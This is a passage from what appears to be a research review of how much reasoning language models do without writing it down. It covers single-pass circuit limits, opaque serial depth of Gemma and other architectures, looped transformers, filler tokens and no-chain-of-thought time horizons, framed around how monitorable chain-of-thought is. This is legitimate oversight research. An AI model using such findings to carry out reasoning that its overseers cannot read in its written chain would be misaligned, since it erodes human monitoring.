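Think@n generated 48 to 50 percent fewer tokens. Any rule that stops half of the answers after 50 tokens would save about as much, so most of this saving doesn't depend on the ratio. Selecting by self-certainty saved 49 to 51 percent, and its accuracy was lower in most cases but higher for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond (76.0 percent). The main comparison doesn't include a vote over 24 randomly chosen answers, which would show how much accuracy the selection adds for the same amount of computation.

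The accuracy gains are small. On a test with 30 questions, one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also chose the 50-token prefix because it did best on AIME 2025, one of the four benchmarks compared. The full vote's accuracy on AIME 2025 is 92.7 percent in one table and 90.0 percent in another, for the same amount of computation, so the gain there could be 2.0 or 4.7 points.

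Unlike the pooled bins, Think@n compares answers to the same question, so its gains can't come from mixing easy and hard questions. But they are weak evidence that harder thinking leads to correct answers, because the ratio is based on only the first 50 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B's answers on AIME 2025 averaged about 6,400 tokens, so this prefix is less than 1 percent of the text. In the sample answers, it covers only the start of setting up the geometry. The ratio may show whether the model has started well, but it can't measure the work on the rest of the solution. Using longer prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens gave accuracies of 92.0 to 92.7 percent, and using the whole answer gave 94.0 percent.

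### Why the directions might differ

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some models tend to oversimplify their reasoning and others to overcomplicate it. Correct solutions would then involve more computation in models that skip necessary steps, and less in models that add unnecessary ones. This could explain why Llama and MiMo differ. But Mistral 7B is an ordinary instruction-tuned model like Llama, and its correct solutions had lower MTD than its incorrect ones, as MiMo's did. The explanation works only if Mistral also overcomplicates its solutions, which nobody has tested.

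Other evidence also suggests that the link with correctness depends on the model. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far hidden states move from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change them most. In models trained for long reasoning, such as Qwen3, correct solutions showed more movement than wrong ones. The difference was large on maths and other reasoning tasks and small on more knowledge-based subjects, such as history and law. The difference was weaker and less consistent in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which weren't trained for long reasoning.

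Their test pools answers to different questions, so difficulty may contribute to the result. The score did still predict correctness when they compared Qwen3-4B's MATH answers of similar length. The weak result in Llama 3.1 8B makes it harder to attribute the PHi result simply to Llama's correct solutions involving more computation.

More likely, the scores measure different things. Information from new tokens, such as intermediate results, can raise PHi loss but should add little to MTD. The same is true of numbers copied from the problem. MTD may instead be high where the solution takes an unexpected turn, which could be a sign of confusion. The deep-thinking ratio may partly reflect confidence, because an uncertain final prediction can resemble the vague predictions of earlier layers and therefore settle early.

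The tests of PHi loss and MTD hold the question constant and control for next-token loss, but neither paper reports a check for length. The test of the deep-thinking ratio does not control for length or next-token loss, and it may not hold the question constant.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could compute all three scores on the same solutions from the same models. Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, MiMo-7B and a Qwen3 reasoning model would cover the main cases. Each model would write 25 solutions to every MATH problem, and the researchers would keep the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For each score, they would report how often a right solution scores higher than a wrong one to the same problem, first for all such pairs and then for pairs with nearly the same length and next-token loss.

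If PHi loss and MTD still had opposite relationships with correctness within Llama, the difference would come from the scores rather than the models. Adding a PHi layer whose prior receives the latest token would then show whether the information in that token is responsible. If all three scores agreed within each model but their relationship with correctness reversed between models, this would support the idea that some models oversimplify and others overcomplicate. If a score was no longer related to correctness once the pairs were matched in length and next-token loss, it would add nothing to those two simpler measures as a predictor of correct answers.

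The experiment is affordable, because the models stay frozen and only the PHi layers and the missing prediction heads need training.

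## What one pass cannot compute

PHi loss, MTD and the deep-thinking ratio estimate what a model did during a forward pass. Theorists have worked out limits on what any forward pass could do. These limits concern serial depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another.

### Layers, width and length

At each layer, a position can use only what it and earlier positions have already computed in the layers below. In a model with 28 layers, a result can therefore go through at most 28 rounds of attention before the model makes its prediction. A wider model or a longer prompt allows more computation in parallel within each round, but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

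Many tasks need few rounds of computation. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs, then adding the 500 results in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds instead of 999. Attention can average over all positions in one layer, which makes counting easy. Tasks become difficult when each step needs the result of the previous one and no such shortcut exists.

Complexity theorists study these limits with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier results that translate transformers into circuits. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit of constant depth can reproduce one forward pass. They assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the problem's length n grows, that the context is no longer than some polynomial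 in n, and that the model's numerical precision, in bits, is proportional to log n, which is enough to count positions. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the precision stays constant too, an even weaker type of circuit is enough.

The circuits have at most polynomially many gates and fall into these classes:

| Class | Gates | Depth | What it can compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
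| AC⁰ (constant precision) | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Sums of two n-bit numbers, but not parity |
| TC⁰ (precision of order log n) | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Counting, sorting, multiplication, parity |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Everything in TC⁰, and probably more |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

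### A problem that probably needs more than one pass

One task starts with five cups in a row and a list of n rearrangements, each equivalent to an even number of swaps. There are 60 such rearrangements, which form the group A₅. The goal is to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list applied in order. A random guess is right one time in 60.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the cup task is as hard as any in NC¹. If circuits in TC⁰ could solve it for every n, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that one pass can't solve the task for every n depends on a conjecture.

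Some other tasks with 60 possible answers are easy. If each item in the list turns the minute hand of a clock by a whole number of minutes, the order doesn't matter, so the model only has to add up the minutes and take the remainder after dividing by 60, which a constant-depth circuit can do.

The theorems describe what happens as n grows and don't give a maximum list length for any particular model. That length could be large. Combining rearrangements in pairs, as one can with numbers, halves the list each round, so 20 rounds are enough for a list of a million. A model with a few dozen layers might be deep enough for any list that fits in its context, if training finds this method.

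To measure how far small transformers get in practice, He and colleagues trained them to output the running result of the cup task at every position without writing anything down. Models with two layers got about the first 8 results right, models with four layers about 30, and models with eight layers about 110, although the longest lists had only 128 items. The number of correct results therefore grew almost fourfold each time the number of layers doubled. Perfect pairing would do much better, doubling that number with every additional layer.

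### How written tokens add depth

When a model writes a token, the next pass can use it from the first layer on. A model that writes down the running result after each rearrangement only has to combine that result with the next rearrangement in each pass, however long the list is. The serial depth of the computation then grows with the number of tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed how much this adds, and *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) restates their result in terms of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If a Turing machine can decide a yes-or-no problem in r(n) steps, where r(n) is at least n, then some transformer can decide it by writing about r(n) tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a transformer's r(n) tokens in time r(n)² + n², up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes precision that grows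 with the logarithm of the total text length, attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, and a modified form of rescaling. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

Le and colleagues prove that a larger budget of tokens makes more problems solvable. Let CoT(r(n)) be the class of problems that some transformer can decide with at most a constant multiple of r(n) tokens. For any reasonably regular r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0,

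CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol means that the second class contains everything in the first and more. For instance, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 tokens but not with any constant multiple of n.

The proof starts from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when given more time. Translating between transformers and Turing machines adds steps, so this theorem alone separates only r(n) from r(n)⁹ tokens. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues pad the input with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of tokens smaller relative to the input length. If r(n) and r(n)^(1+ε) tokens were equally powerful, repeated padding would extend the equality to r(n)⁹, which would contradict the theorem.

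We can conclude little from this result about everyday chains of thought. It doesn't identify a practical problem that needs the larger budget, and it doesn't apply to chains shorter than the input. It also doesn't show whether doubling a chain's length helps, because doubling changes the budget only by a constant factor.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues study models that have already learned to reason in writing. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on it. The ceiling is 1 for the clock task. For long lists in the cup task, it is very close to 1/60 if a slightly stronger version of the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is true.

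The main theorem is that a model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling when its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as a row of dots or a repetition of the question. Producing the replacement and answering from it takes a constant number of passes. Each pass is a constant-depth circuit, so a constant number of them in a row still has constant depth. The theorem holds for any parameters, so no training method can avoid this limit.

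A second theorem shows that a constant-depth circuit cannot closely reproduce the chains of a model that solves the cup task perfectly. The total variation distance between the circuit's distribution of chains and the model's must be at least about 59/60, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

Small transformers that wrote down running results solved the cup task perfectly at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced this chain, accuracy was between 1.48 and 1.88 percent, compared with 1.67 percent for guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning on lists of 32 items reached 71 to 80 percent with the chain and 1.4 to 1.9 percent without it.

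These numbers match the theorem but are weak evidence that the ceiling caused the drop, because accuracy also fell to chance on the clock task, where the ceiling is 1. A model that has learned to read its answer off the chain has not learned another method, whether or not one exists.

Two more results show that training can fail even on computations well within the limits of one pass. On a third task, where the order matters but a constant-depth circuit can still find the answer, models without a chain of thought reached only 25 percent on lists of 128. He and colleagues also trained models to write down only every k-th running result, and their accuracy stayed at chance. For small k, a lack of depth can't be the cause, because four-layer models in the other experiment combined about 30 rearrangements in one pass.

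They then described the cup task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain, the largest model was right 62 percent of the time on lists of 4 and 29 percent on lists of 8. Without a chain, no model exceeded 3 percent at any length, and accuracy was equally low on the tasks whose ceiling is 1. Combining four rotations takes only two rounds, so the depth limit probably didn't cause these failures.

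Nobody knows how many maths competition problems a transformer with a given number of layers could solve in one pass. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models on such problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. This shows how much those models rely on their chains of thought, but another model with the same number of layers might solve more of the problems in one pass.

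### Counting steps in an architecture

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a number for a model's architecture rather than a ceiling for a task. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, want to know how much reasoning a model could do without writing any of it down. Their number, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

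The definition uses circuits whose wires carry numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this size limit, almost any function would be shallow, because a huge lookup table could compute it. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of the computation that leads to any readable point from the readable points before it.

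Finding the shallowest circuit is practically impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in the circuit formed by the network's own operations. Each gate combines at most two numbers, so a sum over n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

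| Part of the network | Multiplication | Sum | ReLU | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening the layers adds little to it. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, the two sums would take 10 steps each and the depth would be 25, while the number of connections between the hidden layers would rise from 16 to over a million.

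For Google's Gemma 3 models, with T tokens in the context, the same method gives:

| Model | Layers | Bound on depth | At full context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the 27B model, 10 layers attend to the whole context, and each sums over all T positions twice. These 20 sums account for the 20 log₂ T term, so doubling the context adds only 20 steps.

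All of these numbers are upper bounds on what the architecture allows. A cleverer circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. More importantly, the count doesn't use the values of the parameters, so it would also be 11,662 for a Gemma 3 27B with random parameters. The trained model may never carry out a chain of reasoning with even a hundred steps. Many of the counted operations also aren't what anyone would call reasoning. In a typical layer of the 1B model, 82 of the 169 steps rescale vectors to a standard size.

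### Which points count as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user choose which points count as readable. They suggest testing whether people can use the information at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or checking whether training mainly pushed that information to resemble human text. Under the second criterion, written reasoning could stop counting as readable after a lot of reinforcement learning.

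In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific and fairly permissive version of the second criterion, which developers can apply before they train a model. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce the outputs at that point by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. It doesn't count if developers have since added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat the outputs as a different type of data, or if they send the training signal back through the point from later computation. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change whether a point counts, even if it turns the written reasoning into gibberish. Opaque serial depth therefore measures how much work a model could do between tokens, not whether anyone can understand the tokens.

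Sheffield and colleagues also count steps differently. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. Under these rules, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490. Both papers treat its tokens as readable, so the difference comes entirely from how they count steps. For example, Sheffield and colleagues let much of the rescaling run in parallel with other operations. Depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same method, and the researchers recommend reporting a secret architecture's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

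Even with one method, a higher depth doesn't always mean a model can do more reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth, mainly because each layer repeatedly normalises groups of 16 numbers. This adds 12,200 steps but involves no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high value as a flaw in their definition.

The choice of readable points matters most for models that don't write one token at a time. DiffusionGemma, also from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. After each step, it passes on the provisional tokens along with a vector for each position, which mixes the vectors of all likely tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth with and without these intermediate results as readable points:

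| Model | Readable points | Bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Tokens | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Prompt and finished text only | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma | Intermediate results as well | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The factor of 28.6 is calculated for all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the factor to roughly 8 to 10.

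To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 percent in each vector's mixture. This didn't hurt benchmark performance, and most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text at or near the vector's position. These results support the lower figure for the present model, though further training could change how it uses the vectors. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because its vectors can represent more than the tokens it first learned. They also doubt that researchers will be able to interpret such vectors as well in larger models.

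The table's baseline raises a question about Brown-Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that mixture-of-experts models tend to be shallower. Using an automatic calculator, they found a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but the first model had only 28 layers and the second had 48. Gemma 4 26B A4B is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its bound is well above the 13,750 that Engels and colleagues report for Gemma 4 31B, which is larger and not a mixture-of-experts model. The calculator counts operations as the code arranges them, so part of either difference could come from how the models were programmed.

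### Looped models and hidden feedback

Some architectures add serial depth without adding tokens. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so ten loops give about ten times the depth. Other models feed the last hidden state back into the first layer in place of a written token, and can repeat this many times before they answer. If the hidden states don't count as readable, the total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of repetitions. A thousand repetitions would increase the depth of a model like Gemma 3 27B from about 11,700 steps to about 11.7 million.

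Passing a hidden state from one token to the next doesn't always make a computation much deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound on the depth of recurrent networks that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that the calculation in Mamba, a recurrent architecture, can be rearranged into a much shallower parallel one, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

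He and colleagues show that their ceiling also applies to loops and hidden feedback if the number of repetitions stays constant as the problem grows. A fixed number of loops may let a model solve longer versions of the cup task, but not versions of every length. If the number of repetitions grows with the problem, they can replace the written chain.

In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a looped transformer in which L loops per written token do the work of L written tokens, so a calculation that took 10,000 tokens would take 1,000 with ten loops. The length of the visible reasoning would then no longer indicate how many steps the model had carried out. This is a mathematical construction without experiments, and it assumes that the right intermediate values are already in the model's memory when it starts writing.

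Outsiders can't calculate these depths for models with secret architectures. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Why a hidden-state score can't locate the limit

A high PHi loss or MTD doesn't show that a model is close to the limit of what it can compute in one pass. For example, suppose a model answers the cup or clock task with a single token, with near certainty, and the shallow predictor can only guess among the 60 possible answers. MTD is then ln 60, or 4.1 nats, for both tasks, although one ceiling is 1/60 and the other is 1. A confident wrong answer would get the same score, because MTD doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

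A low score is just as ambiguous. MTD is close to zero if the list is too long for the model and the model spreads its probability evenly over the 60 answers, or if the shallow predictor can solve the task itself. As with parity, MTD can also miss a result that the model updates step by step while reading.

PHi loss has a similar problem. It measures how much information in the codes was unpredictable, and a model can extract a lot of information in a few parallel steps or very little in a long series of dependent ones. Settling depth is a layer number, but it doesn't necessarily count serial steps either. A token that settles at layer 33 may have gone through fewer than 33 dependent steps, because the late layers may only have converted a finished answer to the output format.

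The scores also describe particular texts, while a ceiling is an average accuracy over many inputs as their length grows. Finding how far a model gets in one pass requires measuring its accuracy without a chain on longer and longer problems, as He and colleagues did with the running results. These measurements still give only a lower bound on what the layers allow, because training may not have found the best method.

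## What models answer without written reasoning

He and colleagues measured accuracy without a chain of thought on small transformers. The same test works on commercial models and doesn't require access to hidden states. In this "no chain of thought" (no-CoT) test, researchers ask a question, require an immediate answer, and see how hard the questions can get before the model starts to fail.

### Blocking the reasoning

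Developers train many current models to reason in writing before they answer, so asking for an immediate answer isn't enough to prevent it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched off the providers' reasoning option and showed each model ten solved examples without any working. Where the provider allowed it, they also started the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token had to belong to the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted an empty block where Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model with public parameters, would normally write its reasoning.

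If the answer is a single number, anyone can see whether the model wrote more than that. Written reasoning is harder to detect when the answer is a program, because a model can reason in comments or in code that does nothing. With closed models, outsiders also have to trust that switching off the reasoning option stops all hidden reasoning.

Even an answer with no written reasoning may take more than one forward pass, because each token needs its own pass. For example, the product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits. The first digit can depend on carries from all the others, so the model must do much of the calculation before writing it, but each later token gets another pass through all the layers. A strict test of a single pass therefore requires one-token answers, like those in the family stories of Curth and colleagues.

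### From accuracy to minutes

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran such a test on maths problems in December 2025. He estimated a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that the model answers correctly half the time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A language model estimated the human times, so any error in its estimates affects the horizon.

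The horizon comes from fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of one-minute questions and 20 percent of nine-minute questions correctly. The curve crosses 50 percent at three minutes, which is halfway between one and nine on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon is three minutes. The model still fails some shorter questions and answers some longer ones, and the curve predicts 6 percent success on 27-minute questions.

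Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarise a much broader study, published in June 2026 under the title *Think Fast*. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related reasoning. The main results were these:

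| | Human time | Reasoning tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5's 50 percent horizon | About 3 minutes | About 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Projection for 2028 | About 7 minutes | About 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | About 25 minutes | About 12,000 |

The time horizon doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject area. GPT-5.5's three minutes can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, because Greenblatt used only maths problems.

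Ward and colleagues had measured human times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest. Using only the measured times hardly changes the doubling time, which becomes 349 days, but widens the interval to 166–1,883 days. The horizon of a single frontier model is also very uncertain, ranging from roughly 20 seconds to an hour. One reason is that the main fit uses mostly short-answer questions, and nearly all of those that take a person more than half an hour come from one benchmark. The 25-minute projection for 2030 is close to the range with the least data.

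The human times assume that people have a calculator, pencil and paper, so multiplying two four-digit numbers counts as a few seconds of work, although it takes much longer by hand. A model that learns to multiply large numbers without written reasoning would therefore gain very little on this scale.

### Counting another model's tokens

The token horizon is based on counts of reasoning tokens rather than human times. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempts every question eight times, and a question's difficulty is the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini used in a successful attempt. Ward and colleagues drop questions that o3-mini never solves. They say that other models rarely answer such questions without reasoning, so dropping them probably has little effect.

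GPT-5.5's token horizon of 1,500 o3-mini tokens measures how much written reasoning it can skip, which may be quite different from how much computation it does in one pass. Each of o3-mini's tokens took a full pass, and a single pass can't carry out 1,500 such passes in sequence. Either most of the tokens weren't necessary steps, or GPT-5.5 did the work in parallel, used a shorter method or remembered part of the answer.

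### Slower growth than with written reasoning

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found earlier that time horizons for software tasks with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as those without it. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged, because most later progress came from written reasoning rather than from doing more in a single pass.

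Hu and colleagues found that training on long written reasoning didn't consistently increase effective depth, which fits this explanation. But METR's tasks require a model to work on software over many steps, while the no-CoT questions mostly have short answers and cover many subjects, so some of the difference in growth could come from the tasks. Testing the same models on the same questions with and without written reasoning would avoid this problem.

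### Models after GPT-5.5

Later work at OpenAI suggests that no-CoT ability is still growing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that it improves with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) in the base model. A model that predicts text better therefore tends to answer more without written reasoning, even if nobody trains it for that. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study compares models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that newer ones can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out detailed intermediate steps.

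It is unclear whether Astra is a looped transformer. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the press report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) "confused" but gave no details. If Astra does loop, a longer no-CoT horizon could come from more serial steps per token rather than better use of the same number of steps.

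### Filler tokens

Researchers can let a model do more computation without written reasoning by putting filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. Each filler token adds a position where the model can work on the question. But the filler is the same for every question, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written calculation can. The model can process the question and filler in one pass, through the same number of layers as the question alone, so filler adds a lot of parallel computation but hardly any serial depth.

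Older models couldn't use it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without. They suggested that the ability might appear at larger scale, and in some recent models it has. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks. The table shows their accuracy in percent without filler and with it:

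| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; …; 3da − 79 = ? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The equations are the best evidence of computation, because they use random numbers and meaningless variable names. The models can't have memorised the answers.

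Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens on DeepSeek V3 to examine the filler positions. In questions like the tungsten one, where the two atomic numbers are 74 and 6, the first number tended to appear at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not, so the error was usually in the addition rather than in recalling the numbers.

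They also checked whether the model uses what the lens finds. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and replaced the stored attention vectors at the filler positions of one question with those of the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases, so the model must take some of its information from the filler positions.

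In the equations task without filler, the intermediate results appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. This fits the idea that filler gives a model more width but no more depth, though Brauer and colleagues stress that this evidence is a visual comparison on a single task.

In the attempts where Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 percent to 39 percent with 25 dots and to 46 percent with 25 numbers. The model generates each of these tokens in a separate pass, but a dot carries no result to the next pass because it is always the same, so the serial depth of the calculation is still that of one pass.

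### Gains without additional work on the question

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multi-step arithmetic, with five to seven nested operations, and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. These are some of the results, again in percent:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
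| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

This table omits the largest gain, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7 to 91.7 percent on arithmetic with filler. Baherwani and colleagues couldn't write the opening of the model's replies themselves, and they warn of selection effects. For most models, their error margins match one standard error over 1,000 answers. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6's results come from about 410 answers without filler and only 80 with it, which suggests strong selection. If those 80 were mostly answers to easier questions, much of the gain could be an artefact.

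The jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 may mean that GPT-5.5 is far better at mental arithmetic, or that some reasoning got past the block, since the researchers couldn't write the start of its replies either. They advise using the results to compare each model with itself, not to rank the models.

Even a real gain from filler may not come from more computation on the question. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication without solved examples, filler still helped after the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, so those positions couldn't have computed anything about the question. Filler can also change how a model replies. Lists of animals or fruits as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

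Brauer and colleagues have better evidence that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 use filler to work on the question. Filler placed before the question didn't help these models, as this account predicts, and the transplanted vectors carried information about particular facts. The explanation may differ between models and tasks.

### Repeating the question

Greenblatt reported in 2025 that repeating the problem also improves recent models' no-CoT performance in maths. Repetition adds positions, as dots do, but it may also help because a position can't attend to later text. If a problem states "ab = 51" and ends with a question, the positions for "ab = 51" can use that question only in the second copy, where they can attend to the whole of the first.

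Repeating the text still hardly changes the serial depth, because the repeated text is fixed in advance. If repetition raises a model's accuracy, the model may have been limited by how the text was arranged rather than by its number of layers. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test repetitions, so their results can't be used to compare the two methods on the same problems.

### Questions with two and three hops

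To find the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, a model first has to find the capital, Chandigarh. This is a two-hop question, and Chandigarh is the bridge between the two facts. With filler, DeepSeek V3 answers 70 percent of such letter questions correctly and Kimi K2 answers 75 percent. Three-hop questions are much harder. Brauer and colleagues cite Greenblatt's finding that Gemini 3 Pro answered 18 percent of them correctly without filler and 34 percent with 300 counting tokens.

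Earlier models did worse in a stricter test. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, so the models could not have memorized the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Their ability to combine facts therefore seems to depend on how they learned them, not just on the number of hops.

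Models can fail a two-hop question even if they can recall each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model may find the bridge correctly but not use it in its higher layers. This could happen because the model identifies the bridge, such as Chandigarh, only in a late layer, after the layers that could look up a fact about it have already run. Brauer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports this, in which moving a hidden state from a late layer back to an early one corrected up to 66 percent of wrong answers.

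Such an intervention lets the model use the same layers twice. The failures it corrects come from a lack of serial depth in practice, even though two lookups take very few steps in theory. But not every model works through the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that models can recall facts from later hops directly, which might help explain why the depth score of Csordás and colleagues stayed flat as the number of hops rose.

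Putting all the facts in the prompt doesn't always help. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives the birth years of three people, then names three more and says only whose birth year each one shares. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time, and none of the models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably did better. Transformers of that size have enough layers for two lookups, so they probably fail because ordinary training at this scale doesn't teach them to chain the lookups.

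### Memory and shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-hop question can be just as misleading as a wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask in which country the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "United States" without working out the year, because the actress and the country often appear together in its training data or because the United States is a common answer.

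To exclude memorized answers, Yang and colleagues remove questions if the first and last names in the chain of facts might have appeared together in training. This filter can only be approximate for models whose training data are secret. Invented facts and random equations are safer, but less like the questions people ask. Ward and colleagues' time horizons have a similar problem because some of their questions test factual recall. The researchers think the horizon tracks reasoning well but imperfectly.

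### Right answers and internal scores

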